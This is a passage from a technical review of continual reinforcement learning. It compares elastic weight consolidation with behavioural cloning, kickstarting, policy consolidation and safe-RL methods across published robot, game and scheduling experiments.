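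Separate output layers probably explain part of the difference. In *Continual World*, each task has its own. Nolle and colleagues don't describe their output layers, but their agents got slightly better at 25-degree parking while training only on perpendicular parking, which would be impossible if 25-degree parking had its own untrained output layer. When Wołczyk and colleagues used one output layer for all ten tasks and added the task's number as an input, EWC's forgetting rose from 0.03 to 0.14 and its forward transfer fell from 0.02 to −0.25, even though they had searched for a new $\lambda$. These changes are far too small to account for the parking results.

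The choice between SAC and PPO could matter in several ways, and one candidate is the spread of the policy's actions. If the parking policy ended its tasks with a standard deviation above the robot arm's 0.089, its Fisher was smaller and the same $\lambda$ gave a weaker penalty. The effect of the algorithm would then again be a matter of penalty strength. Replay is not a candidate, because the robot-arm agent empties its buffer whenever the task changes.

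The minimum importance value of $10^{-5}$ on the robot arm is the least convincing explanation. Multiplied by the $\lambda$ of 10,000, it gives weights with negligible Fisher information a stiffness of 0.1 per task. The uniform penalty needed a stiffness of 100,000 to prevent forgetting, which is a million times stronger, so the minimum can't have contributed much unless many weights received almost no other gradient.

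The parking tasks may also be hard to learn without interference, because they require different manoeuvres from similar positions. This was also the case in the apple task with a small $c$, where learning one phase worsened performance on the other. Robot-arm tasks with separate output layers conflict less directly.

### Forgetting and failure to learn

Several problems can lower an agent's final score. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes catastrophic forgetting from loss of plasticity, in which the changes from earlier training gradually reduce the network's ability to learn anything new. It also describes a stability gap, a sharp drop in an old skill during the switch to a new task, from which the agent later recovers. This temporary drop would affect a robot in use, but a test at the end of the sequence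 would not detect it.

EWC reduces forgetting but makes new tasks harder to learn, and the forgetting score measures only the forgetting. An agent whose weights can't change would have perfect retention while learning nothing new. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), which includes EWC among its baselines, therefore uses three measures of retention. It sets a threshold for each task at 90% of the average best success rate of agents trained on that task from scratch. Coverage is the fraction of tasks on which the agent reached the threshold during its original training. Normalized backward transfer is the relative drop on those tasks only, and threshold retention is the fraction of tasks still above the threshold at the end. The benchmark also counts how many steps the agent needs to get back to the threshold when a task returns. For a skill that the agent can safely practise again,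 quick recovery may matter more than a high score without practice.

These figures would have made the older results easier to interpret. On the robot arm, the agent trained with a uniform penalty forgot as much as the one trained with EWC but learned much less, which coverage would have shown directly. In the parking study, a backward transfer of −0.76 could mean that EWC preserved a little more of each skill than plain PPO did, or that the agent had slightly less skill to forget because it learned the second and third tasks less well. The published averages are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

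Meinert and colleagues also object to using the whole sequence to choose an agent's settings, because an agent that goes through the sequence only once can't do this. Such tuning may have helped EWC on the robot arm. Wołczyk and colleagues chose $\lambda$ for the best final result, and the same settings did much worse when the tasks came in a different order. Some orders may be harder for EWC, so tuning may not fully explain the drop, but 0.66 is an optimistic estimate of how EWC would do on a new sequence.

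Even with the same ten tasks, scores from different papers aren't comparable. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 0.29 for PackNet on the ten-task sequence, compared with 0.83 in the original benchmark. Fine-tuning had a final success rate of 0.02 and forgetting of 0.24, which suggests that the agents learned only about a quarter of the tasks. When agents learn so little, a method's low final score can reflect a failure to learn rather than forgetting.

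Whether instability or loss of plasticity matters more also depends on how the environment changes. Besides the robots with drifting body mass described in the previous section, Chua and colleagues tested a DQN in a 3D world of four connected rooms. One box gave a reward and another a punishment. The boxes swapped roles between tasks, and the floor's slipperiness changed over time. The agent went through the pair of tasks twice. Online EWC did better than resetting the network's last layer to restore its ability to learn, so instability seems to have been the bigger problem here. Synaptic consolidation again learned faster than EWC. On the simulated humanoid, a larger network didn't consistently improve the EWC agent, so a shortage of spare weights probably wasn't holding it back. Chua and colleagues inferred plasticity from the agents' performance rather than measuring it directly.

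## Keeping safe behaviour when conditions change

Reward alone does not show whether an agent still behaves safely. A robot can continue to deliver parcels quickly but stop slowing down near people. Researchers study this with constrained tasks, in which the agent receives a reward and a separate cost at every step. The agent has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost below a limit. Because the limit applies to an average, occasional runs can exceed it.

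EWC does not account for the cost, because the Fisher measures how sensitive the policy is to its parameters, not whether its behaviour is good. Suppose the first action of the two-action policy is safe and the second is dangerous. The Fisher is the same at $p=0.01$ as at $p=0.99$, so EWC protects a policy that almost always acts dangerously as strongly as one that almost always acts safely. If a later task penalises the dangerous action, the EWC penalty slows the correction. EWC can therefore preserve safe behaviour only if the policy was already safe at the anchor.

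### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues tested PPO with EWC on three benchmarks that also measure safety. Two use damaged running robots, a half-cheetah and a four-legged ant, whose condition changes every million steps. Their reward rises with speed, but every step above a speed limit (3.21 metres per second for the half-cheetah, 2.62 for the ant) adds a cost of 1. In the third, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with two million steps per task, and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 when it lies on its side.

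They tried two ways of making PPO with EWC safer. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward and leaves the Fisher penalty as it was. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward alone and gives less weight to costly samples when it estimates the Fisher:

$$F_i=\frac1N\sum_n\frac{1}{c_n+1}\left(\frac{\partial\log\pi_{\theta^*}(a_n\mid s_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2,$$

where $c_n$ is the cost of sample $n$. The idea is to let the agent forget what it did when it was unsafe.

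The comparison also includes three safe-learning methods without EWC. CPO (constrained policy optimization) adds a cost limit to TRPO's update. PPO-Lag subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward and raises the multiple when the agent exceeds the limit. CPPO-PID does the same but uses a more elaborate rule to set the multiple. The table gives averages over the robot's three conditions and five random seeds. Normalised forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next, divided by the range of rewards. Total cost is the cost recorded per visit during training, shown with its spread across seeds.

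| Method | Half-cheetah: reward | Half-cheetah: forgetting | Half-cheetah: cost | Ant: forgetting | Ant: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 | 0.022 | 9,181 ± 3,031 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 | 0.008 | 11,062 ± 2,273 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 | 0.006 | 11,209 ± 1,457 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 | 0.051 | 312 ± 66 |
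| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 | 0.303 | 886 ± 86 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 | 0.001 | 1,010 ± 369 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 | 0.013 | 801 ± 83 |

On the half-cheetah, adding EWC to PPO did not meaningfully change forgetting or cost. Subtracting five times the cost from the reward cut the total cost by about 95%, far more than the spread can explain. This is unsurprising, since with that penalty a step above the limit is worthwhile only if the robot runs faster than about 8 metres per second. The differences between Safe EWC and the three safe-learning methods are less certain. With the front leg missing, Safe EWC's cost was 359 with a spread of 613, so one of the five seeds probably accounts for most of the cost.

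Safe EWC's lower forgetting is also hard to interpret. For the intact half-cheetah, reward dropped by 363 with Safe EWC and 591 with PPO, a difference of about one and a half standard errors. On the ant, Safe EWC forgot more than PPO. No experiment combined the reduced reward with plain PPO, so the benefit of the Fisher penalty within Safe EWC is unknown. A speed limit alone might reduce forgetting by keeping the agent from settling into a fast, easily disrupted gait.

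*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), the group's first study, made EWC look more effective, but it did not include plain PPO in the comparison. It reported that on returning to the intact half-cheetah, CPO lost 47% of its earlier reward, PPO with EWC lost 26% and Safe EWC lost 20%. In the later results, plain PPO forgets no more than PPO with EWC, while CPO forgets far more, so much of the original gap probably came from using PPO rather than CPO.

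Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Total cost was then 6,423, and they suggest that the cost term was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss. A simpler explanation is that the term had no effect, because a recorded cost is a fixed number and its gradient with respect to the weights is zero. The published reward, forgetting, cost and spreads for this version are identical to those of PPO with EWC.

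### Safe because it does nothing

The arm was a much harder test for the methods that take cost into account.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.89 | 0.440 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.88 | 0.366 | 130,253 ± 207,225 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.79 | 0.510 | 126,259 ± 251,985 |
| Safe EWC | 0.14 | 0.070 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |
| CPO | 0.85 | 0.560 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
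| PPO-Lag | 0.12 | 0.025 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.01 | −0.618 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |

Safe EWC succeeded in only 14% of episodes. Its success rate was 39% on the button task, 3% on the tap task and zero on the drawer task. Its forgetting of 0.070 is therefore weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because the agent had learned very little that it could forget.

The factor of 5 is a likely cause. In the 2025 study, Coursey and colleagues calculated it by dividing the highest reward by the highest cost on a running robot, for which a violation has a cost of 1 per step. They kept the same factor for the arm, although a mug on its side has a cost of 90 per step. Knocking the mug over therefore reduces the reward by 450 at every step until the arm rights it, or by up to 225,000 over a 500-step episode. An agent can do well under this penalty by staying away from the mug, and so from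 the target behind it.

PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID adjust their own factors but also failed, perhaps for a related reason. Coursey and colleagues set the cost limit to 25, reasoning that a tilt of 25 degrees is acceptable. But their definition applies the limit to the sum of costs over time, so a mug tilted by 25 degrees would reach it in about one step. If the code follows the definition, these agents had to meet a far stricter standard than intended.

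CPO kept a high success rate, but its safety cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned. The mug was equally fragile throughout, but the agent had learned to avoid it along one path and did not carry this over to another. Safe EWC showed no such jump, but its arm rarely reached the target and so had fewer chances to hit the mug.

### Why weighting by cost does not work

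Cost-Fisher EWC did not reduce violations on any of the three benchmarks by more than the spread between runs. On the running robots, the formula can have little effect because the cost of a step is either 0 or 1, so each sample's weight is either 1 or ½. If an agent breaks the speed limit at every sampled step, the Fisher value for every network weight is halved, which is the same as using ordinary EWC with $\lambda$ reduced from 12.9 to 6.5.

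On the arm, the weighting is much stronger, but it falls on the wrong actions. The movement that knocks the mug over gets almost full weight because the mug is still upright or nearly upright when it happens. Once the mug is on its side, every later step has a weight of 1/91, however sensible the arm's movements are. The Fisher comes from a single episode, so an accident near the start would remove nearly all protection from the rest of the skill. This could explain why Cost-Fisher EWC forgot more than ordinary EWC, and slightly more than PPO with no penalty. Most of the gap between the two EWC methods comes from the drawer task, where forgetting was 0.48 for Cost-Fisher EWC and 0.25 for ordinary EWC. With spreads of 0.18 and 0.31 over five seeds, chance could also explain that difference.

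Assigning each cost to the action that caused it would fix the timing but not the larger problem, which is that removing protection from an unsafe habit only makes it easier to change. The new task's reward determines how the habit changes, and on the running robots that reward favours speed.

### Anchoring the response to rare events

EWC is more likely to preserve a desired behaviour if the anchor is a policy that does only that. Gracla, Bockelmann and Dekorsy (2023), in *A Multi-Task Approach to Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation*, applied this idea to a simulated wireless base station. At each step, a scheduler divides ten blocks of transmission capacity among five users. There is a 1 in 10,000 chance per step that a waiting job becomes a priority message, such as an emergency signal, which the scheduler must send in full within that step. The reward rises with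 the amount of data sent, and the penalty for missing a priority message is five times the penalty for missing an ordinary one.

Ordinary training lasts 300,000 steps and includes only about 30 priority messages, so the scheduler did not learn to handle them. Gracla and colleagues therefore trained in two stages. In the first, a priority message came up at every step. They then stored the weights and their importance values, and trained on the normal simulation with an EWC penalty of strength $10^5$, $10^6$ or $10^7$.

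They compared this with training on a simulation in which priority messages had a 20% probability per step, and with gradient episodic memory (GEM), which stores samples from the first stage and alters any update that would increase the loss on them. All three approaches handled priority messages well and recovered most or all of the overall performance lost by training on priority messages alone. EWC lost more overall performance than GEM but handled priority messages more easily at every setting tried, while GEM needed a large memory (the sizes tested ranged from 512 to 65,536 samples).

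The clearest result came from a further round of training with no priority messages. The scheduler from the 20% simulation completely forgot how to handle them. GEM reached the best overall performance of any method, and the EWC scheduler kept both its overall performance and its handling of priority messages. This is direct evidence that EWC can retain a skill the agent no longer practises, but it comes from only one simulated problem, with three repetitions and one protected skill. No scheduler went through both stages without the penalty, so the first comparison doesn't separate the effect of EWC from that of the head start.

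The importance values were not strictly Fisher values. The companion paper *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Scheduling via Weight Anchoring* (Gracla, Beck and colleagues, 2023) explains that they come from the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps. The scheduler's actor outputs a single allocation instead of a probability distribution, so these are gradients of the critic's reward estimate, not of a log-probability. Adam also averages the gradient over a batch, here of 256 samples, before squaring it. As with the batched estimator, this makes the values small, which may be why the penalty strengths had to be so large.

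### An average penalty and a single fatal step

Even with a safe anchor, EWC limits only the average change in behaviour over the old states, and one wrong action in one state can cause an accident. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, measured this risk on Frozen Lake, a small grid on which an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. For each of ten seeds, they trained an agent to be safe on one layout, trained it further with PPO on a layout with different holes, and then tested it on the first layout again.

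| Training on the new layout | Dangerous states handled safely | Runs without a fall | Runs reaching the old goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| PPO with EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% |

A dangerous state is one in which at least one action can lead into a hole. EWC raised the number of safe agents from one in ten to six in ten. Agents trained with EWC handled an average of 94% of dangerous states safely, but four in ten still fell into a hole because their remaining errors lay on the path they took. On a larger 8×8 grid, agents trained with EWC handled 79% of dangerous states safely, and only 12% of runs avoided a fall.

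SafeAdapt replaces EWC's penalty with hard limits on the weights. From a list of the unsafe actions in every dangerous state, it computes a box around the anchor, with a separate width for each weight. It proves that, for every setting of the weights inside the box, the agent's most likely action in each dangerous state is safe. The proof requires the safe actions to have a combined probability above $M/(1+M)$, where $M$ is the number of safe actions. With three safe actions out of four, for example, the threshold is 0.75, so at least one safe action has a probability above 0.25 and the unsafe action has a probability below 0.25. After each PPO step, the method moves any weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

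Unlike a quadratic penalty, the box keeps the parameters within its bounds however large the gradient is. The safety guarantee holds only if the number of states is finite, someone can label the unsafe actions, and the agent always takes its most likely action. The box may also contain no good solution to the new task. On the largest grid, SafeAdapt reached the new goal in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other two methods.

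The comparison probably understates what EWC can do. Anisimov and colleagues report a single penalty strength, 5,000, and every EWC agent still solved the new Frozen Lake layout, so the penalty could have been stronger. But in their other environment, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, EWC already lowered the reward on the new task from 0.96 to 0.86 without handling any more of the dangerous states safely. SafeAdapt also uses the list of unsafe actions, which EWC is not given. Estimating the Fisher information only from dangerous states would be a simple way to give EWC some of that information, although EWC would still provide no guarantee.

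### When old safety rules stop being safe

Robots trained in simulation have to adapt to the real world after deployment, where trying new actions can be dangerous. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, combine safe reinforcement learning with continual learning. They first train the policy in many randomly varied simulations, which makes it robust but inefficient on any particular robot. The policy then adapts on the real robot. According to the review *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a penalty holds the policy's important weights in place while the estimates of reward and cost remain free to change. The robots adapted with less forgetting and kept their average costs under control in the conditions tested. Leaving the estimates unpenalized is consistent with the robot-arm experiments, in which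 penalizing the critic only did harm.

The same review warns that old safety labels need checking against current conditions. A car's usual following distance may be safe in light traffic but too short in dense traffic. An EWC penalty anchored to the policy learned in light traffic would then resist lengthening that distance, even though the policy was safe when it was learned.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, a method that adapts the safety limits themselves. It forecasts traffic density, other drivers' aggressiveness and sensor noise, and tightens the limits before conditions get worse. It also divides the remaining cost budget over the remaining steps. With 10 units left for 100 steps, each step may cost at most 0.1, and less if the forecast is risky or if conditions are changing faster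 than the agent has recently adapted. In a simulated motorway merge, LILAC+ caused fewer violations than fixed limits, with competitive reward. But it read the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them from its sensors.

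## Penalising changes in actions instead of changes in weights

EWC's penalty approximates the KL divergence between the old and new policies on the old task's states, using a quadratic formula and only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. An agent that keeps some of the old states can avoid both approximations by running the new policy on those states and directly penalizing the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities. In experiments published between 2022 and 2026, output penalties of this kind usually beat EWC, mostly because agents learned new tasks better with them.

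In the apple task, a combined change of both weights improves the agent in phase 1 without changing its behaviour in phase 2. EWC penalizes this change, but a penalty on the phase 2 action probabilities is exactly zero for it, which leaves more room for learning.

### Testing the quadratic formula

The two-action policy has only one weight, so its Fisher matrix has no off-diagonal entries and any error comes from the quadratic approximation alone. The table gives the KL divergence in nats for three large changes in $p$. It also gives the pull, which is the size of the penalty's gradient at the new weight when the penalty strength is 1.

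| Change in $p$ | Exact KL | Fisher formula | Exact pull | Formula's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 to 0.01 | 4.50 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 to 0.98 | 1.27 | 1.89 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

The formula gives about a tenth of the correct pull if the old policy was confident, so EWC barely resists the loss of a mastered skill. If the old policy was undecided, the pull is twice what it should be, and EWC makes it needlessly hard for the agent to settle on an action. Tuning $\lambda$ cannot fix both errors, because a sixfold increase would correct the penalty in the first row but make the one in the last row nine times too large.

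The exact pull equals the change in $p$, so it never exceeds 1, and a strong enough reward can still override it. An output penalty measures forgetting more accurately than EWC but does not always prevent it.

This error is smaller for robot controllers with a Gaussian policy. If the standard deviation stays fixed, the KL divergence is exactly quadratic in the mean, so the error arises only because the mean is not a linear function of the weights. For these controllers, the missing off-diagonal entries of the Fisher matrix may well be the bigger problem.

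With large changes, the order of the two policies also affects the divergence. For the move from 0.99 to 0.5, it is 0.64 nats from the old policy to the new one but 1.61 nats from the new policy to the old one. The second figure is larger because the new policy often takes an action that the old one almost never took. Researchers have used both orders, and EWC's formula is the same for either.

### Behavioural cloning on stored states

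Behavioural cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded behaviour. To protect an old skill with it, the agent saves a sample of states at the end of the old task, together with the old policy's action probabilities in each. While it learns the new task, it draws batches from this store $\mathcal B$ and adds the following loss, times a penalty strength, to its ordinary one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal B}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

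Here $\pi_*$ is the old policy. The loss needs no rewards from the old task. The average divergence on the stored states also measures how much the old behaviour has changed, so the agent can check for forgetting at any time.

Cloning fails if the agent is not allowed to keep old data, for instance for privacy reasons, or if the stored states leave out important situations. Cloning also preserves the old policy's mistakes along with its skills, as EWC does.

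### Kickstarting on the states the agent visits now

Kickstarting keeps a frozen copy of the old policy, called the teacher, and penalises the new policy, called the student, for diverging from it in the states the student visits, so it needs no stored states. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to speed up the training of new agents, not to prevent forgetting. The student can have a different architecture from the teacher because the penalty compares only their outputs.

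The weight on the penalty for departing from the teacher's actions has to shrink during training. Schmitt and colleagues trained a large student on a suite of 30 tasks in 3D worlds, using a small teacher that scored 39.7. With a constant weight of 1, the student reached 40.0 after a billion frames and only 41.2 after ten billion. When the weight fell steadily to zero over the first two billion frames, the student finished at 60.8, compared with 51.9 for the same network trained from scratch. A permanent penalty would prevent forgetting better, but it would also keep the student near the teacher's level.

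Kickstarting has a more basic flaw as a way to protect old skills. In the apple task, an agent trained only on phase 2 walks left, and it also walks left in phase 1 if $c$ is small. Kickstarting during phase 1 would therefore penalise walking right, which the agent has to learn. It would protect the phase 2 skill only indirectly, through the shared weights.

That indirect protection can still help. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned language models and robot models and found that the loss of earlier abilities depended on the KL divergence from the original policy, measured on the new task. However, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that, on mathematics problems, a KL penalty towards the original language model led to more forgetting than replaying the model's past successes.

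### Policy consolidation

Both cloning and kickstarting need someone to choose which policy to preserve. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) avoids this choice with a chain of eight networks. Only the first acts and learns from reward. Each of the others is trained to match its neighbours' action probabilities while staying close to its own previous version. The penalty for departing from that version quadruples from one network to the next, starting at 0.5 and reaching 8,192 for the last, which therefore changes very slowly and pulls the rest of the chain towards older behaviour.

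Kaplanis and colleagues adapted synaptic consolidation, the chain of weight copies that did better than EWC in Chua and colleagues' experiments. They replaced the distances between weights with KL divergences between policies.

They switched simulated robots between two similar tasks every million steps, for 20 million steps. On a pair of humanoid tasks, none of the PPO variants they tried learned both, while policy consolidation kept improving on each. In a sumo contest between four-legged robots, the final agent beat almost all its earlier versions, whereas the performance of agents trained with clipped PPO fluctuated a lot. The experiments did not include EWC, and the robot results come from three runs per setting.

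When the task changed, even the slowest networks in the chain soon performed badly on the previous task, so they did not store old skills as one might expect. The acting network performed better than all of them at almost all times. Kaplanis and colleagues suggest that matching single actions is not enough to preserve whole sequences of actions. Another likely cause is that the loss averages every divergence over the states the agent currently visits, so, as with a trust region, nothing directly constrains behaviour in other states. The agent also learned slowly at first, because the chain held it near its untrained starting policy, and it struggled when tasks alternated much faster.

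### Skills lost before the agent can use them

In their 2024 fine-tuning study, Wołczyk and colleagues compared EWC with cloning and kickstarting on problems where an agent begins with useful skills. They measured success only on the new task.

They distinguish two ways this happens. In a state coverage gap, the agent has trained only on the later part of a task (the FAR states) and has to learn the beginning from scratch. In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent has learned the whole task by imitating an expert, but small errors stop it from getting far. It then practises mostly on the early states and forgets the rest.

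#### NetHack

NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, is an example of the imperfect cloning gap. The pre-trained policy had learned from 115 billion steps played by a rule-based program, but unlike that program, it rarely left the first level. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned it with a version of PPO and tested each fine-tuned policy on 1,000 games.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
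| Pre-trained policy, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Training from scratch | 776 |
| Fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed nearly everything the policy had learned. Kickstarting doubled the score, which was the best result for a neural network at the time. EWC retained much of the skill for a while and then deteriorated, leaving the agent worse than before fine-tuning. One possible reason is the error in EWC's quadratic approximation. NetHack has discrete actions, so the Fisher information would have been small wherever the imitating policy was confident.

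Kickstarting suits this case because the teacher's actions are reasonable in nearly every state. It may also have beaten cloning partly because its penalty weight shrank during training and cloning's did not. Kickstarting had more trouble with Sokoban, a set of box-pushing puzzles deeper in the dungeon. Early in fine-tuning, the agent never reached the puzzles, so it could not learn from the teacher's actions there. Cloning preserved the agent's skill at the puzzles because it used states from the rule-based program's games, which included them.

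#### Montezuma's Revenge

Wołczyk and colleagues trained a policy on Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onwards, then fine-tuned it from the first room, which creates a state coverage gap. Under plain fine-tuning, the success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably and began to recover only after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room again.

EWC and cloning both kept the success rate in Room 7 close to its original level. But cloning raised the final score for the whole game, while EWC sped up learning and then levelled off at a lower score than plain fine-tuning. Since both methods preserved the skill in that room, EWC's lower score probably comes from restricting learning in the rest of the game.

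#### The four-stage robot task

In the robot-arm task from the first section, the arm already knew how to unplug a peg and push an object around a wall, and the new stages were hammering in a nail and pushing an object. With cloning, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of episodes. Replay, which kept 10,000 steps from the known stages in SAC's buffer, ranked second, and EWC ranked third. All three did far better than plain fine-tuning, which was no better than training from scratch.

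Wołczyk and colleagues also varied the number of unfamiliar stages before the known ones. The table gives forward transfer for the final stage. A value of 0 means the earlier training did not help.

| New stages first | Fine-tuning | EWC | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

EWC performed nearly as well as cloning with one new stage. With more new stages, cloning's performance held steady while EWC's dropped, as one would expect if the weights move further from the anchor and EWC's approximation becomes less accurate.

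Cloning still performed well here with only 100 stored samples, although performance on the known skills dipped further at the start. Kickstarting failed completely on both the robot task and Montezuma's Revenge, because its teacher had not been trained on the early states and its outputs there were useless.

How far EWC fell behind cloning also depended on the setup. EWC almost matched cloning when the known stages came in the middle of the sequence, but tended to fail when the network had only two hidden layers. When the known stages came first, the agent practised them from the beginning, and plain fine-tuning worked as well as any other method.

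### Cloning on Continual World

In their 2022 follow-up to *Continual World*, Wołczyk and colleagues added cloning to the methods they had tested on sequences of robot-arm tasks. The agent stored 10,000 samples per task. Success just after training is again the sum of final success and forgetting.

| Sequence and method | Success just after training | Forgetting | Final success | Forward transfer |
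|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, EWC | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 10 tasks, cloning | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 20 tasks, EWC | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.61 | −0.15 |
| 20 tasks, cloning | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.36 |

Cloning's final success rate was 0.20 higher on the shorter sequence, but only 0.04 of that came from less forgetting, and the other 0.16 came from learning the tasks better. Cloning also gave slightly more forward transfer than training without any protection, which reached 0.31 on the ten tasks. Cloning had no such benefit on pairs of tasks, so Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that an agent that remembers many tasks can draw on the most useful ones.

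Part of EWC's slow learning was avoidable. When the agent began each task by trying its old policies and exploring with the best one, instead of acting at random, EWC's final success on the 20-task sequence rose from 0.60 to 0.71 and its forward transfer from −0.14 to 0.28. The same change barely helped an agent without protection against forgetting, which had presumably forgotten the policies it was trying to reuse. So the skills that EWC preserves can help with new tasks, at least as a source of experience. Cloning's final success also rose, from 0.83 to 0.87, and stayed well above EWC's.

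### When the network outputs values

Cloning the critic as well as the actor hurt performance on *Continual World*, as applying EWC to the critic had. But a DQN has only a value network, so an output penalty has to act on the values. In *Don't Forget the Critic*, Poole, Quinn and colleagues (2026) stored state-action pairs with their estimated values and penalized the squared difference between the current and stored estimates. They trained agents on sequences of five related tasks and repeated each sequence four times.

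The plain version was unreliable. In the hardest sequence, the agent had to find a staircase in each room, and some rooms had monsters, traps or limited vision. The scores below are returns averaged over all of training and all five tasks.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| DQN | 0.60 |
| Plain value penalty | 0.64 |
| EWC | 0.72 |
| Double DQN | 0.77 |
| Improved value penalty | 0.91 |

EWC beat the plain penalty on three of the five tasks. With the plain penalty, the agent learned well in some runs and failed entirely in others. It failed when it had learned the first task poorly, because it then stored wrong values and kept returning to them. Poole and colleagues fixed this by adding samples throughout training, refreshing the stored values for the current task, and applying the penalty from the start instead of after the first task.

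The improved version was the best method in all three environments, partly because it remembered more and partly because its penalty stabilised learning on the first task. Double DQN, a variant that corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values, scored higher than EWC despite having no protection against forgetting. Unstable value learning was evidently a large part of the problem in these rooms, so the ranking is weaker evidence of how well each method prevents forgetting than it first appears.

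### Robot assembly in 2026

The same pattern appears with much larger models. *ACCRUE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a pretrained robot model to propose arm movements and a small actor to refine them. The actor learned simulated assembly tasks one after another. To preserve earlier skills, the method keeps the last episodes of each task and penalises the squared difference between the actor's current outputs and its outputs at the end of the previous task. The FORGE sequence has three tasks (inserting a peg, meshing gears and threading a nut), and AutoMate has five tasks with differently shaped plugs.

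| Benchmark and method | Average success while learning | Forgetting | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, no protection | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| FORGE, EWC | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| FORGE, output penalty | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| AutoMate, no protection | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| AutoMate, EWC | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| AutoMate, output penalty | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

On both benchmarks, EWC performed worse overall than the agent with no protection, because it reduced learning more than it reduced forgetting. On AutoMate, it forgot almost as little as the output penalty did. On FORGE, it forgot more and learned less than the output penalty, so a different $\lambda$ would probably have improved one at the expense of the other.

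Storing old episodes was not enough by itself. When Kim and colleagues kept the same number of episodes but trained on them with the ordinary reward objective, forgetting on FORGE was 0.52, worse than without protection. Unlike the output penalty, this objective relies on the critic. Kim and colleagues argue that the critic's estimates for old tasks become unreliable, and that using them to update the actor damages the old skills.

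The amount of stored data mattered more than in the 2024 robot task. On one FORGE sequence, forgetting fell from 0.19 with ten episodes per task to 0.06 with 100. Using 200 episodes did not reduce it further (0.08).

### What each method has to keep

EWC needs the old task's states once, to compute the Fisher. After it has stored the Fisher and the anchor, it needs no old data. However, an agent could save a sample of those states for cloning when it computes the Fisher, so EWC's advantage is for agents that are allowed to use old data briefly but not keep it. If no old states are available, kickstarting can still work, since it requires only the old policy.

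EWC does not always need less memory than cloning. In *Continual World*, a state consists of 12 numbers and the policy outputs eight (a mean and a standard deviation for each of four action components), so storing 10,000 samples for cloning takes 200,000 numbers per task. The actor has about 200,000 weights in its hidden layers, and EWC with a single penalty stores two numbers for each, or about 400,000 in total. Cloning therefore needs about half as much memory as EWC for one task, the same amount for two, and five times as much for ten. It needs far more when states are images. A state in Montezuma's Revenge is four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so 10,000 states take 282 million numbers.

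EWC also requires the least computation during training. Cloning on *Continual World* processed 128 stored samples alongside every 128 new ones. Kickstarting has to run the teacher on every batch, and policy consolidation trains eight networks instead of one. Wołczyk and colleagues therefore recommend considering EWC when computation is scarce or old data cannot be used. In their 2024 experiments, EWC improved on plain fine-tuning during at least part of training in all three environments, although cloning did better than EWC in each.

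## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

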